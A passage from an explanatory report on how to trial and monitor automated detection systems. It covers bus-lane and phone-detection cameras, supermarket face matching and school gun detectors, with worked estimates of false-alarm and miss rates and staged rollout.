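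The school must also decide beforehand when the trial ends. Suppose the system averages one false alarm a day, and the vendor may stop as soon as three days pass without one. On average, the vendor would wait only about 19 days for such a stretch, and could then present it as a successful three-day test.

### Warnings before fines

Traffic agencies can put a system into use while limiting the harm from its errors by sending letters without fines. New York's bus lane cameras issue warnings for the first 60 days on each new route, as state law requires, according to METRO Magazine. On routes that already had an older camera programme, fines for blocking the bus lane continue during the warning period.

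QNS's *MTA expands traffic enforcement program on 20 new bus routes this month* (2024) reported that warnings on the M79 and nine other routes would start on 30 September 2024. The transit agency told Rose that this period is normally a "shakeout phase" in which it finds and fixes faults. On the M79 and Bx35, however, the system sent fines during the warning period, so its faults cost drivers money.

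Checking a few notices might have been enough to find the parking fault. More than one in five of the mistaken tickets on these routes were for legally parked cars. If the mistaken tickets were the only notices issued in that period, a random sample of 20 would have missed the fault less than 1% of the time. The sample would have had to be larger if there were many other notices.

The agency can't rely on drivers to do this checking, because a letter without a fine gives them little reason to complain. George Han's complaints began with tickets that cost him hundreds of dollars. Warning periods began on three more routes in December 2025 (MTA, 2025) and on two more in April 2026 (METRO Magazine, 2026). These periods will work as tests only if somebody checks a sample of the notices.

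New South Wales introduced its phone detection cameras in more stages. Three companies took part in tests in October 2018, according to The New Daily's *High-tech cameras to catch Sydney drivers using their mobile phones* (2018). From January to June 2019, the state ran a pilot without fines. Traffic Technology Today's *Thousands of drivers caught using a phone during first week* reports that the cameras checked 8.5 million vehicles and identified more than 100,000 drivers illegally using phones. The state then sent warning letters for three months before fines began in March 2020, and it planned to expand gradually to about 135 million checks a year by 2023.

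This order is sensible, but the pilot's published totals don't show how many drivers the system wrongly flagged or missed. According to carsales, the pilot used only two cameras, on the M4 motorway and Anzac Parade. Even if all 8.5 million results had been correct, the rule of three would have put the error rate below one in 2.8 million only for those two roads.

Drivers also change their behaviour once fines begin. In South Australia, police sent notices for 0.42% of vehicles in the last 30 days of the warning period and 0.23% in the first month of fines, according to South Australia Police's *Mobile phone detection cameras making their mark* (2024). They issued 68,252 warnings over three months, then 28,120 fines over the next three (South Australia Police's *Mobile phone detection camera three month expiation update*). The police credit the warnings for the drop, which is plausible, but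 reviewers may also have become stricter once money was involved.

If fewer drivers offend while the false alarm rate stays the same, a larger share of notices will be wrong. Suppose police wrongly send notices to 0.02% of vehicles. Those would make up about 5% of all notices in the last month of warnings but 9% in the first month of fines. Precision measured during the warning period may therefore be too high an estimate for the period of fines.

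### A trial in 25 supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, tried live face matching in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The system scanned 225,972,004 faces and raised 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches, according to 1News' *Foodstuffs successfully trials facial recognition* (2025). The other 534 alerts (31%) were about one for every 423,000 faces scanned.

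Staff acting on the alerts approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*. The human check evidently stopped most of the unconfirmed alerts, but not all of them.

Nine errors among 226 million faces is a very low rate, but it still means one error per store every 19 months, so a chain of 200 similar stores could expect about ten a month. The count is also uncertain, and repeated trials of this size could plausibly average as many as 16 errors.

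The privacy commissioner ran an inquiry alongside the trial, which is rare among the cases in earlier sections. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* (2025) found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. But the commissioner wanted improvements before the company made the system permanent or added stores. A gradual rollout needs a point at which someone decides whether to expand, because otherwise a pilot can grow into full use without that decision, as at Rite Aid.

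The three stages could work as follows.

| Stage | What happens after an alert | Who labels it | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The system stores it, and staff don't act on it | Independent reviewers who can't see the score | False alarms or misses exceed the limit set beforehand |
| Warning period | Reviewers check it, and the driver gets a letter | The reviewers, with an independent check of a random sample | The sample reveals a fault that could affect many drivers |
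| Gradual rollout | Staff at a few sites act on it | Staff record every outcome, and auditors recheck some | Somebody suffers harm, or staff can't keep up with the alerts |

A warning period doesn't suit every system. When a camera detects a driving offence, police can send the driver a warning letter instead of a fine. They can't send armed officers to a school on a trial basis, so a gun detector has to go directly from a silent trial and drills to a rollout in a few schools.

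### When to test again

A clean test result applies only to the software, camera position and surroundings tested. Waymo's August 2025 software release introduced its school bus fault into cars that had been driving for years. Moving a camera is like opening a new site, and the wildlife classifier's error rate doubled at new locations. A fixed camera's surroundings can also change, for example when a school installs brighter lamps or a team gets new equipment.

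Repeating the full test after every update would be impractical, but testers can run the old and new versions on the same footage. They then need to label only the clips on which the results differ, since the old labels still apply to the rest. The comparison should start with video straight from the camera, because a test on stored clips in the old file format would not have revealed the fault in Toronto.

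Between tests, the operator should track the number of alerts per camera, the share that reviewers confirm and how long reviews take. If alerts were independent, a network that averages 12 a day would get 25 or more in one day by chance only about once in four years. After such a day, someone should check for a new lamp or a changed setting. The operator should also investigate a sudden drop, because a dirty lens reduces false alarms as well as real detections.

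A district can learn little about misses from alert counts. It could instead stage 25 walks with replicas every month. If the software stayed the same and missed none of them for a year, the district would have 300 results and could estimate that the miss rate was below 1%.

Monitors' findings also have to reach the developer. In Queensland, the transport department holds quarterly performance reviews and passes the revenue office's feedback on to the camera company, according to the Queensland Audit Office. The company's contract sets targets for how accurately the software selects photographs for human review.

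### Errors too rare to measure

To show with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in a given period, testers need three such periods in which it doesn't happen. For one false alarm a day, that is a manageable three days. But to show that a false alarm would bring armed officers to a student less than once in ten years, a school district would have to run the whole network for 30 years without such an incident, and the vendor would replace the software many times before then.

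Staged tests can shorten this for situations somebody has thought of. Suppose students carry instruments in a gun-like pose past the cameras 20 times a year. If 300 staged versions set off no alert, this situation should cause fewer than one false alarm every five years. But the figure of 20 is a guess, and the calculation leaves out every situation nobody thought to stage.

Multiplying the error rates of successive checks doesn't solve the problem either, because the software and the reviewers tend to be wrong about the same images.

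An operator who can't show that the error rate is low enough can still reduce the harm from each error. Officers could see the picture before they arrive, and dispatchers could tell them whether anyone has confirmed the gun or cancelled the alert. A district can test both measures in a drill within a day.

No comparable drill can measure how well a detector finds a gun in a real attack. Most districts will never record a shooting, so they will have to use actors with replica guns to estimate how many guns the system misses, however long it runs.
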